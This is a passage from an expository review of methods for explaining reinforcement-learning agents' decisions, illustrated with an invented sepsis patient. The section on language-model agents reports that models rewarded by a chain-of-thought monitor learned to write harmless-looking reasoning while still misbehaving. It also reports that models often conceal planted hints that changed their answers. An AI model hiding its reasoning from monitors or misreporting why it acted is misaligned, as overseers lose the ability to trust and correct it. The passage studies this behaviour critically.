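The bonus shrinks as the simulation moves away from its starting state, according to the weight w = exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the start and σ is chosen by the designer. The simulated agent gets 37 per cent of the full bonus at a distance of σ and almost none at 3σ, so by then it has returned to its own policy. Another setting controls how strictly the agent follows the plan. The agent can take the user's action at every step near the start, or take other actions first if they create more chances to follow the plan later.

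In a pilot study, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations and chose the one that helped them more. They tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to explanations of one action, and more information to less. The study did not test whether the explanations improved understanding. The researchers note that the best single move in such a simple grid was usually obvious, which may have made explanations of it seem trivial.

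### Tracing causes through a graph

Another approach describes how an action helps the agent reach its goal. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) presents an action influence model for this purpose. An engineer first draws a graph of which variables affect which others and labels each arrow with the action that produces the effect. While the agent trains, the program estimates the size of each effect from the agent's recorded experience.

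The main example is an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. A user might ask why it built a supply depot instead of barracks. The program follows the arrows from each action to the agent's goals, keeps the beginning and end of each chain, and compares them. It then outputs the explanation that having more supply depots would help the agent reach its goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. The agent had one depot, and the model calculated that three would be best.

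This answer explains the benefit of the depot but does not describe what would have happened if the agent had built barracks. The graph represents the game rather than the agent's reasoning, because the agent learned to play without the graph. The researchers tested the model by using it to predict the agent's next action. With the simplest type of equation, its predictions were right 95 per cent of the time in StarCraft II, but only 57 per cent of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements the model could not handle properly.

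For a sepsis agent, someone would have to draw a causal diagram of how fluids, vasopressors, blood pressure and organ damage affect each other, and a wrong arrow could produce a convincing but false explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) presents a method that learns the arrows from data, but people must still specify the variables.

Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. After watching clips of the game, participants predicted the agent's next action in eight new situations. They scored two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

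| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 |
| Variables relevant to the action | 9.0 |
| Detailed causal explanation | 10.2 |
| Simpler causal explanation | 10.9 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little. The simpler causal explanations did significantly better than both no explanation and the list of relevant variables, but the detailed ones did not. Neither kind significantly increased trust in the agent.

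The researchers' follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), examined 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about the agent. Most mentioned a future action that the current one made possible, such as attacking later with soldiers trained now. The paper adds these future actions to the causal explanations and reports better results than two earlier methods in a study of 90 people. For the daughter, such an explanation might mention that a low dose now leaves room to increase it later, which a comparison of the two doses' side effects would miss.

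### Why action values are not enough

A simulation shows what the agent's policy would lead to in a particular model, but the agent's learned predictions may differ. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of games. The agent overestimated its chance of going over 21 if it drew another card, so it stopped drawing too early. A simulation with the correct odds would show that drawing another card was safer than the agent predicted, but not that the agent stopped because of this error.

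Yau and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that whenever a decision problem has more than one optimal policy, an agent's expectations cannot be worked out from its action values after training. Their proof uses an agent that goes up or down and then makes one more move. On either route, the better second move earns 2 and the worse one earns 1, so without discounting, going up and going down are both worth 2. Someone who knows only that the starting position is worth 2 cannot tell which route the agent expects to take.

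This example depends on a tie, but the problem can also arise without one, because different futures can add up to the same value. The low dose's value of 0.71 could mean a 78 per cent chance of survival with penalties of 0.07, or a 74 per cent chance with penalties of 0.03. The theorem rules out a general method for inferring an agent's expectations from its values alone, but it does not rule out simulation, which also uses a model of the environment.

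Yau and colleagues therefore record the expectations during training. For every state and action, their program keeps a belief map, H, of how often the agent expects to reach each later state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. It updates the map whenever Q-learning updates the corresponding value:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a) ]

The term 1(s, a) counts the current visit, and a⁺ is again the best action in the next state. This update has the same form as the Q-learning update, with visits in place of rewards. Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding the results gives the action value exactly. The proof requires that the state and action fully determine the reward, and that both the map and the values start at zero. The reward-weighted sum then equals the action value at the start, and each update keeps them equal.

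The guarantee does not hold for deep networks because they start with random weights, which make the map and the values disagree before training begins. Yau and colleagues still got informative maps from a network that drove a simulated taxi, but they warn that a wrong map could lead people to blame the wrong party after an accident.

Some medical agents are simple enough for exact belief maps. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) describes the AI Clinician, a sepsis system that sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 treatments. A full set of belief maps for its 18,750 combinations of state and treatment would contain about 350 million numbers, which an ordinary computer can store. But a hospital buying such an agent would have to ask for the maps before training, because it could not recover them from the agent's action values later.

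### Four simulations of one patient

The sepsis patient's doctor might ask why the agent does not keep her on the high dose for the next 24 hours. If the agent decides every four hours, van der Waa and colleagues' method could simulate an agent that favours the high dose for about six decisions and then returns to its own policy. The invented results below include three other simulations for comparison. The results match the agent's earlier penalties if its designers scored a drug injury as −0.3 and fluid overload as −0.2.

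| Simulated treatment | Survival | Drug injury | Fluid overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose now, then the agent's policy | 78% | 10% | 20% |
| High dose now, then the agent's policy | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| High dose for 24 hours, then the agent's policy | 76% | 55% | 5% |
| High dose now, then the doctors' usual care | 75% | 40% | 10% |

One high dose gives the patient a slightly better chance of survival than the low dose, but a full day of high doses gives her a worse one. An explanation that mentions only "the high dose" could support the claim that it is better than the low dose or the claim that it is worse. The bonus complicates the comparison because it depends on how much the patient's condition has changed, not on how much time has passed. In the simulation, a patient whose condition hardly changed would stay on the high dose for longer.

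The comparison also depends on what happens after the alternative action. If the doctor overrides the agent and keeps control, the last row applies. To produce that row, engineers need models of both how doctors treat patients and how patients respond.

Van der Waa and colleagues suggest predicting consequences by taking the most probable next state at each step, or by keeping track of all the possibilities. The first, simpler method could hide the main danger of the 24-hour plan. Even if the whole 55 per cent risk of drug injury fell within those six decisions, the risk at each decision would be only about 12 per cent. The most probable next state would never include an injury, so the explanation would not mention it.

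*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* makes the same criticism and offers an alternative. Its method learns the average outcome at each future step, or the probability of an event such as a drug injury, directly from recorded experience. Van der Waa and colleagues allow the program to learn a model of the environment, so the paper is wrong to say that they assume a fully known one. The newer method changes only the first action and then follows the agent's policy, so it could produce the first two rows of the table but not the other two.

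The forecast also stops at a fixed time limit. With a discount factor of 0.99 for each four-hour step, a three-day forecast could leave out up to 83 per cent of the largest possible value. If the agent receives its reward for survival only when the patient leaves hospital, the forecast might show the side effects of each dose but nothing about survival.

Finally, the meaning of the comparison depends on which model of the patient the simulation uses. The AI Clinician was trained by policy iteration, which uses estimated probabilities of moving between states. A simulation that used the same probabilities would show the predictions behind the agent's choice. An agent trained by Q-learning has no such model, so engineers would have to train one separately, and its small errors can build up over a long simulation. A more accurate model might give the doctor better information about her patient,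 but it would less faithfully explain why the agent chose the low dose.

### Watching both outcomes

COViz, which produced the videos that Amitai and colleagues tested on simulated highway driving, forces the agent to take its second-best action once, lets it follow its own policy for seven more steps, and shows the result alongside what the agent actually did. COViz runs these steps in the driving simulator, so it doesn't need a separate model that could be wrong about the simulated road.

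The researchers trained three agents that put different weights on changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants watched each agent in four situations and then judged which of two goals it weighted more heavily. In the first study, each person saw one type of explanation. In the second, each person saw all three types, one for each agent.

| Explanation | Correct answers, 115 people | Correct answers, 49 people |
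|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent's own behaviour | 31% | Not tested |
| Videos of both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Bars showing each reward component | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bars | 64% | 63% |

Participants did no better with the videos alone than with the bars, but they did significantly better with the two combined than with either one. In the second study, participants always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them. The first study did not have this problem and produced almost the same result. Yet 57 per cent of the second study's participants ranked the videos alone first.

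The researchers selected atypical situations. They first chose those where the agent's best and second-best actions differed most in value, but the agent often returned to its original path after the forced action, so the two videos looked almost identical. They then chose situations where the two paths ended in states of very different value. In another experiment, they sampled situations by how often the agent encountered them. In the less informative ones, people beat chance with videos and bars together, but not with either alone. This matters in medicine because a doctor has to ask about the patient she is treating, whether or not the situation is informative.

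### When a contrast does not help

A comparison also gives people more to keep in mind. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested this with explanations of an agent's whole policy for moving through a maze. A complete explanation was a decision tree that gave the agent's action in every position. A contrastive one gave the action only where it differed from the policy of a character called Alice, which participants had memorised, and marked all other positions "same as Alice".

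Of the 87 people recruited online, 36 failed the practice questions and were excluded. The remaining 51 used both types of explanation to predict the agent's next move. The small trees had four or five endpoints, and the large ones had nine or ten.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Which was faster to use? | Which seemed easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete |
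| Small | Large | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference |

The contrastive explanation was never significantly better, even when it was much shorter. Accuracy did not differ significantly either. Forgetting Alice's policy is unlikely to explain these results, because 98 per cent of participants correctly answered a question about it halfway through. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping her policy in mind while reading the tree may have taken extra effort.

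These trees did not predict consequences, so the results do not show that comparing two doses would fail. But they suggest that a designer should show both outcomes on the screen instead of describing one as a change from the other. A contrast might work better when the complete explanation is too large to read, as it often is for real policies but was not in the maze.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

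Recent work has done more to extend these methods than to test them on professionals. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports an online experiment in which people compared an agent's behaviour before and after an update. Side-by-side demonstrations that highlighted the differences helped them judge whether the update was an improvement, and made them less likely to assume that it was. Such demonstrations could help a hospital decide whether to install a retrained agent, but they do not explain a decision about one patient.

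*CLARITY* (2025) describes a system closer to clinical use. It simulates how a brain tumour would develop under several treatments and recommends the one with the lowest predicted risk. Two medical experts compared its recommendations with the treatments physicians had given, without knowing which was which. The experts judged only the treatments, so the experiment did not test whether seeing the simulated alternatives helps a doctor decide.

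*Beyond Prediction* concludes that few explanation methods for reinforcement learning work well on noisy clinical data. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) similarly reports that researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. None of these recent results shows that comparing predicted outcomes improves decisions by doctors, traders or vehicle engineers. The highway studies concern driving, but their participants were members of the public.

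An older study gives some idea of how doctors might use such comparisons. Sivaraman and colleagues watched 24 intensive care clinicians treat sepsis cases with advice from the AI Clinician. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the system but did not appear to change how often they agreed with it. Some ignored the advice, and others accepted or rejected it as a whole. Many followed one part of a recommendation while changing or delaying another.

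A doctor who negotiates has a more specific alternative in mind than the agent's second choice. She might want to give the recommended vasopressor now but wait an hour before giving more fluid. Van der Waa and colleagues' method could in principle simulate her plan, because it starts from the user's question. But the AI Clinician divides treatment into four-hour periods, so its model cannot represent a one-hour delay.

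## Finding what would have changed the agent's choice

A search for a counterfactual state keeps the policy fixed and looks for the smallest change in the patient's condition that would make the agent choose differently, whereas simulating another treatment keeps the patient the same and changes the action. For the invented sepsis patient, the search might find that the agent would have chosen the high dose of vasopressor if her mean blood pressure had been 58 mmHg instead of 62.

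### The smallest change that alters the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining an automated decision about a person by describing what would have changed it. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have accepted her at £45,000. The applicant can use this information without knowing how the model works. The EU's Court of Justice has since described such a statement as one possible way to explain a credit score.

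To find the changed input x′, a program minimises this quantity:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the changed input, y′ is the score the person wants, and d measures how far x′ is from the real input x. The program increases λ until the score is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data, then adding up the results, so that a pound of income does not count as much as a year of age. Using this distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

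They tested the method on a neural network that predicted law students' grades. With a simpler distance measure, the program proposed a previous grade average of −1.6 for one student and a race of 0.3 for another, although the data coded race as 0 or 1. With the better measure, and race restricted to 0 or 1, the results were sensible. The program also changed the race of both Black students in the examples but of none of the white ones, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. A feature can influence a decision without appearing in the smallest change, so its absence doesn't show that the decision ignored it.

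For a policy π in state s, the task is to find the state s′ with the smallest distance d(s, s′) that meets three conditions:

- The agent chooses differently, so π(s′) ≠ π(s). If someone asks about a particular alternative a′, the condition is π(s′) = a′.
- The state is realistic, meaning that it could exist.
- The state is reachable, meaning that events could lead to it from the present situation or from a recent one.

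Wachter and colleagues' formula covers only the first condition. Without the second, a search could change dozens of a patient's measurements by amounts too small to matter medically. Researchers use similar searches to fool image classifiers with changes that people can barely see.

### Redrawing a video game

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, applied the idea to agents that play Atari games. Changing individual pixels tends to produce visual noise, so their program changes the agent's internal summary of the picture instead. A second network compresses this summary into a point z₀, in a space designed so that nearby points correspond to plausible situations. The program then looks for a point z that minimises

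‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′))

The first term keeps z close to the starting point, and the second falls as the agent becomes more likely to choose the alternative action a′. A generator network then draws the game as it would look at the new point. In one image from Space Invaders, removing a single enemy changes the agent's action from moving left and shooting to moving right.

Thirty people rated how real the images looked on a scale from 1 to 6, giving generated images an average of 4.00 and real ones 4.97. Olson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but with a gap of almost a point, that result hardly shows that the images looked equally real. In another game, the generator drew two submarines, although the player only ever has one.

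The images still helped people find a fault. Olson and colleagues trained one Space Invaders agent normally and another that could not see its own ship, and both scored about the same. After watching videos of the two, 17 of 30 people (57 per cent) correctly picked the faulty agent. After also studying 20 generated examples, 27 (90 per cent) did, and 60 per cent identified what it could not see. A separate group of 30 studied real frames instead, chosen as the most similar ones in which the agent had acted differently. Their success rate fell from 63 to 47 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant. The real frames often differed from the original in too many ways to show which difference had changed the agent's action.

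The experiment therefore supports using counterfactual states to audit an agent before release. It did not test whether these states help someone judge a single decision, and the researchers did not try to explain the long-term effects of following a policy.

### Goals, events and the route to the present

A state can look almost identical to the current one and still be impossible to reach from it. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a chess position that differs only slightly from the one on the board, but that no sequence of legal moves could produce. They therefore argue that the distance between two states should depend on both how similar they look and how many steps separate them.

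They also argue that the features of the current state are often the wrong thing to change. A passenger in a self-driving taxi may wonder why it is taking a long route. The useful answer could be that it would have gone directly if its current goal were to drop her off rather than collect somebody else. In other cases the cause is an outside event, such as a blocked road, or the weight the agent gives to speed over safety. The cause may also be a past event, as when an agent in a simple maze heads for the blue lock because it picked up the blue key earlier.

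How an engineer would test these explanations depends on how the agent works. If the taxi's goal is one of the policy's inputs, a program can change it like any other feature. The sepsis agent's goal is built into its reward, so changing the penalty for drug injury would mean retraining the agent. Past events affect an ordinary policy only through their effects on the current state, such as the key the agent is holding. Changing the past can still make the search more realistic, because an earlier dose of fluid would change the patient's blood pressure, heart rate and fluid balance together.

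### An exact search

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, avoid image generators by working with states that are short lists of separate facts. In a standard taxi game, these facts are the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. Changing a number by one step counts as a distance of 1, and so does any change of category.

Their program checks every state one step from the original, then every state two steps away, and so on. The first states where the agent acts differently are the minimal counterfactuals. The program needs only the policy's action in each state, so it does not rely on an approximation of the policy. It also maps the robustness region, the connected set of states around the original where the agent would take the same action.

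The researchers compared an agent at three stages of training. In one situation, the taxi was in the same place as its passenger and the right action was to pick him up. The untrained agent drove into a wall instead, and its robustness region (the connected states in which it would take the same action) contained nine states. The half-trained and fully trained agents both picked up the passenger, and their region contained three states that differed only in the destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger changed their action, as it should. In another situation, the half-trained agent drove the wrong way and would have acted differently after any single change to the state. The fully trained agent correctly drove south and would have done so in 125 connected states.

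The size of the region is not enough to judge whether a decision is sound. A region of three states indicated precision when the taxi picked up a passenger, but Elashkin and Grumberg interpret a region of two states in a different maze game as a sign of a fragile policy. To draw either conclusion, one has to know how much the right action ought to vary. The method does not require the changed states to be reachable. An exhaustive search becomes slow when the region is large, so for such cases a shorter version stops once it has found the nearest counterfactuals.

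### Counterfactuals for a bike-sharing scheme

The 2026 paper *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* studies a more practical problem than the grid worlds and Atari games used in earlier work. Its agent moves bikes between five stations in a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme. Each state has 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station.

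The researchers compared four methods on the 100 states where the agent's choice mattered most. GANterfactual-RL uses a generator, as Olson and colleagues' program does. The three versions of RACCER try sequences of actions in the simulator. RACCER-HTS and RACCER-Advance search forward from the current state, while RACCER-Rewind returns to an earlier state and searches for a different past that would have led to another decision.

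| Method | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under a millisecond, after many hours of training | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER-HTS | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

A state counted as plausible if it passed three checks on the stations' capacity, such as no station holding more bikes than it had room for. The generator's states failed these checks in almost a fifth of cases. RACCER's states all passed because they came from the simulator, which enforces the rules.

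Even RACCER-HTS changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, too many for most people to take in. The researchers also counted any different action as an alternative, so an explanation might only show why the agent moved ten bikes rather than nine. They did not test the explanations on users.

RACCER would be harder to use in a hospital. The researchers had to modify their simulator to restart from any earlier moment, but a patient cannot be returned to an earlier condition on demand. Engineers would therefore need a model of how the patient responds to treatment, and the method's guarantee of realistic states would be only as reliable as that model.

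### What a threshold of 58 tells a doctor

Suppose a program lowers the sepsis patient's recorded mean blood pressure one step at a time, keeps everything else the same, and finds that the agent switches to the high dose at 58 mmHg. The doctor learns that the recommendation depends on blood pressure and that the current reading is 4 mmHg above the switching point. If the doctor suspects that the monitor reads too high, she has good reason to check it. If she would normally raise the dose at 60, she also knows where she and the agent disagree.

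The threshold does not predict what the agent will recommend later. If the patient's pressure falls to 58, her heart rate and other measurements will probably change too, and the agent might then choose something else. The threshold also does not show what the agent would do at 54. A neural network could switch back to the low dose there, and a search that stops at the nearest change would miss it.

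The search may describe a patient who could not exist. Mean blood pressure is roughly the lower (diastolic) reading plus a third of the gap between the lower and upper (systolic) readings. If her record shows 84 over 51, the mean is about 62. Changing only the mean to 58 creates an inconsistent record, and the agent was probably never trained on one like it. A better search would change all three numbers together, for example to 78 over 48 with a mean of 58.

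Other changes might produce the same switch, and which one is smallest depends on how the program measures distance. The figures below are invented and assume a typical spread of 8 mmHg for blood pressure and 10 years for age.

| Change that leads to the high dose | Distance if each step counts as 1 | Distance divided by typical spread |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure from 62 to 58 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Age from 71 to 60 | 11 | 1.1 |
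| Chronic kidney disease from "no" to "yes" | 1 | Undefined if fewer than half of patients have it |

Elashkin and Grumberg's distance would select kidney disease, while Wachter and colleagues' would select blood pressure and need a special rule for kidney disease. Both answers would be faithful to the agent. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would help here. The doctor could ignore the change in age unless the record was wrong, but the change in kidney disease might prompt her to check the patient's history.

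None of these changes shows whether the high dose would have been better for the actual patient. At 62 mmHg, the agent's value estimates were 0.71 for the low dose and 0.70 for the high dose. At 58, they might be 0.64 and 0.65. The high dose would then rank first even though its estimate had fallen, because the estimate for the low dose had fallen further. The search shows only that the ranking changed. If the agent underestimates the value of high doses because doctors reserved them for the sickest patients, it may switch too late. The search would still correctly identify the pressure at which the agent switches, but that threshold would be medically wrong.

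Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such statements describe a model's beliefs, which "need not reflect reality". In their medical example, a program calculated that one woman's diabetes risk score would be 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3. She could easily take that level as a treatment target, but the program had no information about whether changing her insulin would change her risk.

### Testing the inputs said to matter

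Saliency maps are a simpler kind of explanation. They colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to an agent. To make one, a program may blur or cover small areas of the image and measure how much the network's output changes. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that researchers had based on saliency maps. Only three of those claims had further experimental evidence behind them.

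Atrey and colleagues then tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps can highlight the area around it, which suggests that the agents have learned to aim at tunnels. Using a version of the game that let them move the bricks, the researchers shifted the tunnel sideways or mirrored the scene. If the claim were true, the highlighted area should have followed the tunnel, but it did not, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle as well.

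The pixels highlighted in the original map may still have affected the network's output, but it was a mistake to infer from this that the agent recognised tunnels in general. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing the game itself. Blurring pixels is a poor substitute because it creates images that the game could never produce.

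The lists of influential measurements in Nagendran and colleagues' sepsis experiment have a similar weakness. A doctor who sees blood pressure at the top of the list cannot tell whether a higher or a lower reading would have led to a different dose. To find out, someone has to change the reading, along with the measurements that depend on it, and rerun the policy.

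## Explanations the agent writes in words

An agent built on a language model can write an explanation itself, without somebody running a counterfactual search or a doctor interpreting a threshold such as 58 mmHg. For the hypothetical sepsis patient, it might write that it considered fluids alone, a low dose of vasopressor and a high dose, and rejected the high dose because of the risk of drug injury. The patient's daughter could understand this without help. But the explanation doesn't prove that the agent compared the three treatments, or that it rejected the high dose for that reason.

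### How a model comes to write its reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this in the usual terms of reinforcement learning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Researchers call the text a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so a chain of thought can influence the answer and often improves it.

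Suppose a developer rewards a model only for the dose it recommends. In one chain of thought, the model rejects the high dose because the drug could injure the patient. In another, it never mentions the high dose. If the model recommends the low dose both times, it earns the same reward. Training on outcomes therefore favours text that leads to good answers, whether or not the text describes how the model reached them.

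Developers can also reward an agent for the reasoning it writes. *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe* (2026) presents ATHENA-R1, which earns rewards for gathering evidence, basing its reasoning on results from database searches and other tools, and avoiding redundant steps. It reached 82.9 per cent accuracy on treatment reasoning, but this figure does not show whether the written reasons determined its answers. A log of its searches would be firmer evidence of how it reached them, because it would at least record what information the agent had obtained.

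Rewarding an agent for what it writes can make its explanations misleading. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers included a chain-of-thought monitor's verdict in the reward. The models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave.

An agent's explanation can be false without any such pressure. Barez and colleagues cite research into how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, it combined a rough lookup (something near 36 plus something near 60) with a more exact calculation. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, its explanation described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

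### Testing with a planted hint

The most common test of faithfulness adds something to the input that should not affect the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one version. Researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line claiming that a Stanford professor favours a different, randomly chosen option. They look only at cases where the model switches to that option, and check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor.

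A hospital could test a sepsis agent in the same way by adding a note that a senior consultant prefers the high dose.

| Agent's recommendation | Explanation mentions the consultant | Explanation omits the consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the high dose | Discloses what changed the choice | Hides what changed the choice |
| Stays at the low dose | Reports an opinion that made no difference | Gives no sign of a problem |

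Anthropic published the best-known results in 2025, from tests of reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Barez and colleagues report that Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. They also cite a separate study in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the same reasoning training. That training seems to help a good deal, but DeepSeek-R1's scores in the two studies differ by 20 percentage points.

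These models are no longer among the most capable, and newer ones may do better or worse. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews such experiments, notes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A hospital therefore could not assume that a faithfulness score from quiz questions applies to a model's explanations of drug doses.

Hint tests have other weaknesses. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that a keyword search can find a hint that had no influence on the answer. Even a perfect score would apply only to the factor that researchers planted. An agent that always disclosed the consultant's opinion could still leave out a quirk of the hospital's records that lowered its estimate for the high dose.

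Researchers can also test the reasons the agent does give. If it writes that it rejected the high dose because of kidney disease, they can delete the kidney disease from the record and run the agent again. A change to the high dose would support the explanation. If the agent still recommends the low dose, the explanation may be false, or the patient's age may have been enough by itself to rule out the high dose. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that language models often have several internal routes to the same answer, so one unchanged recommendation is only weak evidence that the explanation is false.

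### Driving models that explain themselves

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short reason, and then plans a path for the next six seconds. This takes about a tenth of a second. A typical reason from this family of models is "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." It gives a manoeuvre and a cause but no rejected alternative. If such a model had been driving the car that hit the cyclist, the reason "Brake for the fallen cyclist" would not have shown whether the model had evaluated swerving.

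NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to make the reasons and paths agree. It reported that their consistency improved by 37 per cent and that the quality of the reasoning, as judged by another AI model, improved by 45 per cent.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested two Alpamayo models, AutoVLA and ORION. In one experiment, they rewrote each model's reason so that it called for a different manoeuvre, left the images unchanged, and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. In another experiment, they checked whether the path ended on the side the original reason named.

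| Model | Effect of a contradictory reason, as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras | Paths that ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | About 0% | Too few cases |
| AutoVLA | 10% | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA's reasons usually named the correct side but did little to determine the path. Deleting the reason moved the path more than twice as far as contradicting it did. A passenger could learn from the text which way the car was about to go, but an investigator should not treat the text as the cause of the manoeuvre.

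Alpamayo-1.5 had the opposite problem. Its path responded more to the content of the reason, but the side named in the reason predicted where the path ended no better than chance. Some of these mismatches may come from how the researchers measured direction, since a car that nudges right on a road bending left can still end up to the left of where it was pointing. But AutoVLA did much better on the same driving events, so bends in the road probably do not explain the whole difference.

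The comparison between the Alpamayo models is useful because, according to Manalu and colleagues, they share a design and only version 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning. Version 1.5 responded more consistently to different kinds of rewriting than the tested copy of Alpamayo-R1, but its stated directions were no more accurate. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, updated in August 2026, lists a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which the experiment did not include.

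Manalu and colleagues also erased from the camera images the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that they respond to what the cameras show. But the path did not always change with the explanation. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its explanation from nudging right to nudging left, while the path stayed about the same.

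Two more studies found a weak link between reasons and paths. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave driving models reasons for emergency braking, turning or accelerating hard in the same scene, but the paths were nearly identical whenever the models had camera images or a record of the car's motion. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the reasoning during training made little difference to planning scores, while removing navigation and vehicle data lowered them sharply.

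The way developers prepare training examples may contribute to this. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes a method that works out what a car did from its recorded path, then uses AI models to infer a reason from the scene. The inferred reason may be sensible, but nobody knows whether it was the human driver's. A model trained on such examples learns to produce reasons that fit a manoeuvre.

*WorkDrive* (2026) describes a reward that is higher when the declared manoeuvre agrees with the direction of the path. This should make the description of the manoeuvre more accurate, but the reward does not check the stated cause. A car that slowed for the vehicle ahead could earn the full reward for writing that it was turning left because of roadworks, as long as it did turn left.

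### A sepsis agent with unused alternatives

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, describe a system that considers several treatments but explains only one. Every four hours, it chooses among 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid in these steps:

1. A language model trained to imitate clinicians assigns a probability to each combination.
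2. The system draws eight candidates at random according to those probabilities. Some are usually the same, leaving between four and five different treatments on average.
3. A separate numerical model estimates each candidate's value twice. If the two estimates differ too much, the system sets that candidate aside, unless this would leave none.
4. The system recommends the remaining candidate with the highest estimated value.
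5. Another language model writes a rationale for that treatment from the patient's recent measurements.

The model that writes the rationale is not given the estimated values, so the rationale cannot explain why the system rejected another treatment. Pei and colleagues state that they do not treat the rationale as an account of how the system chose. They generate it last so that persuasive writing cannot affect the choice of treatment.

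The system could reject the high dose because it never drew it, because its two estimates for that dose disagreed, or because the dose had a lower value. If the language model gives the best-rated treatment a probability of 20 per cent, the chance that it appears in none of eight draws is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. The system would then recommend something else without having evaluated the treatment it would have rated highest, and a doctor who read only the rationale would not know this.

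Pei and colleagues checked 1,000 rationales and found that they mentioned shock more often when the patient had higher lactate, a sign of poor blood supply. This shows that the rationales vary with the patient's condition, but not that they explain the agent's choice. The training examples were based on explanations by an AI model that had been given each patient's outcome. The researchers removed the outcomes but could not rule out that some hindsight remained.

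The system could give doctors a much better account of the alternatives with little extra work. It already has the candidates and their estimated values, so a program could display them beside the rationale. Pei and colleagues have not tested the system with clinicians.

### Medical explanations that miss the change

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, made small changes to medical exam questions, such as swapping "mild" for "severe" or changing the patient's age. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, one model still discussed the acute illness in its chain of thought and gave the same answer.

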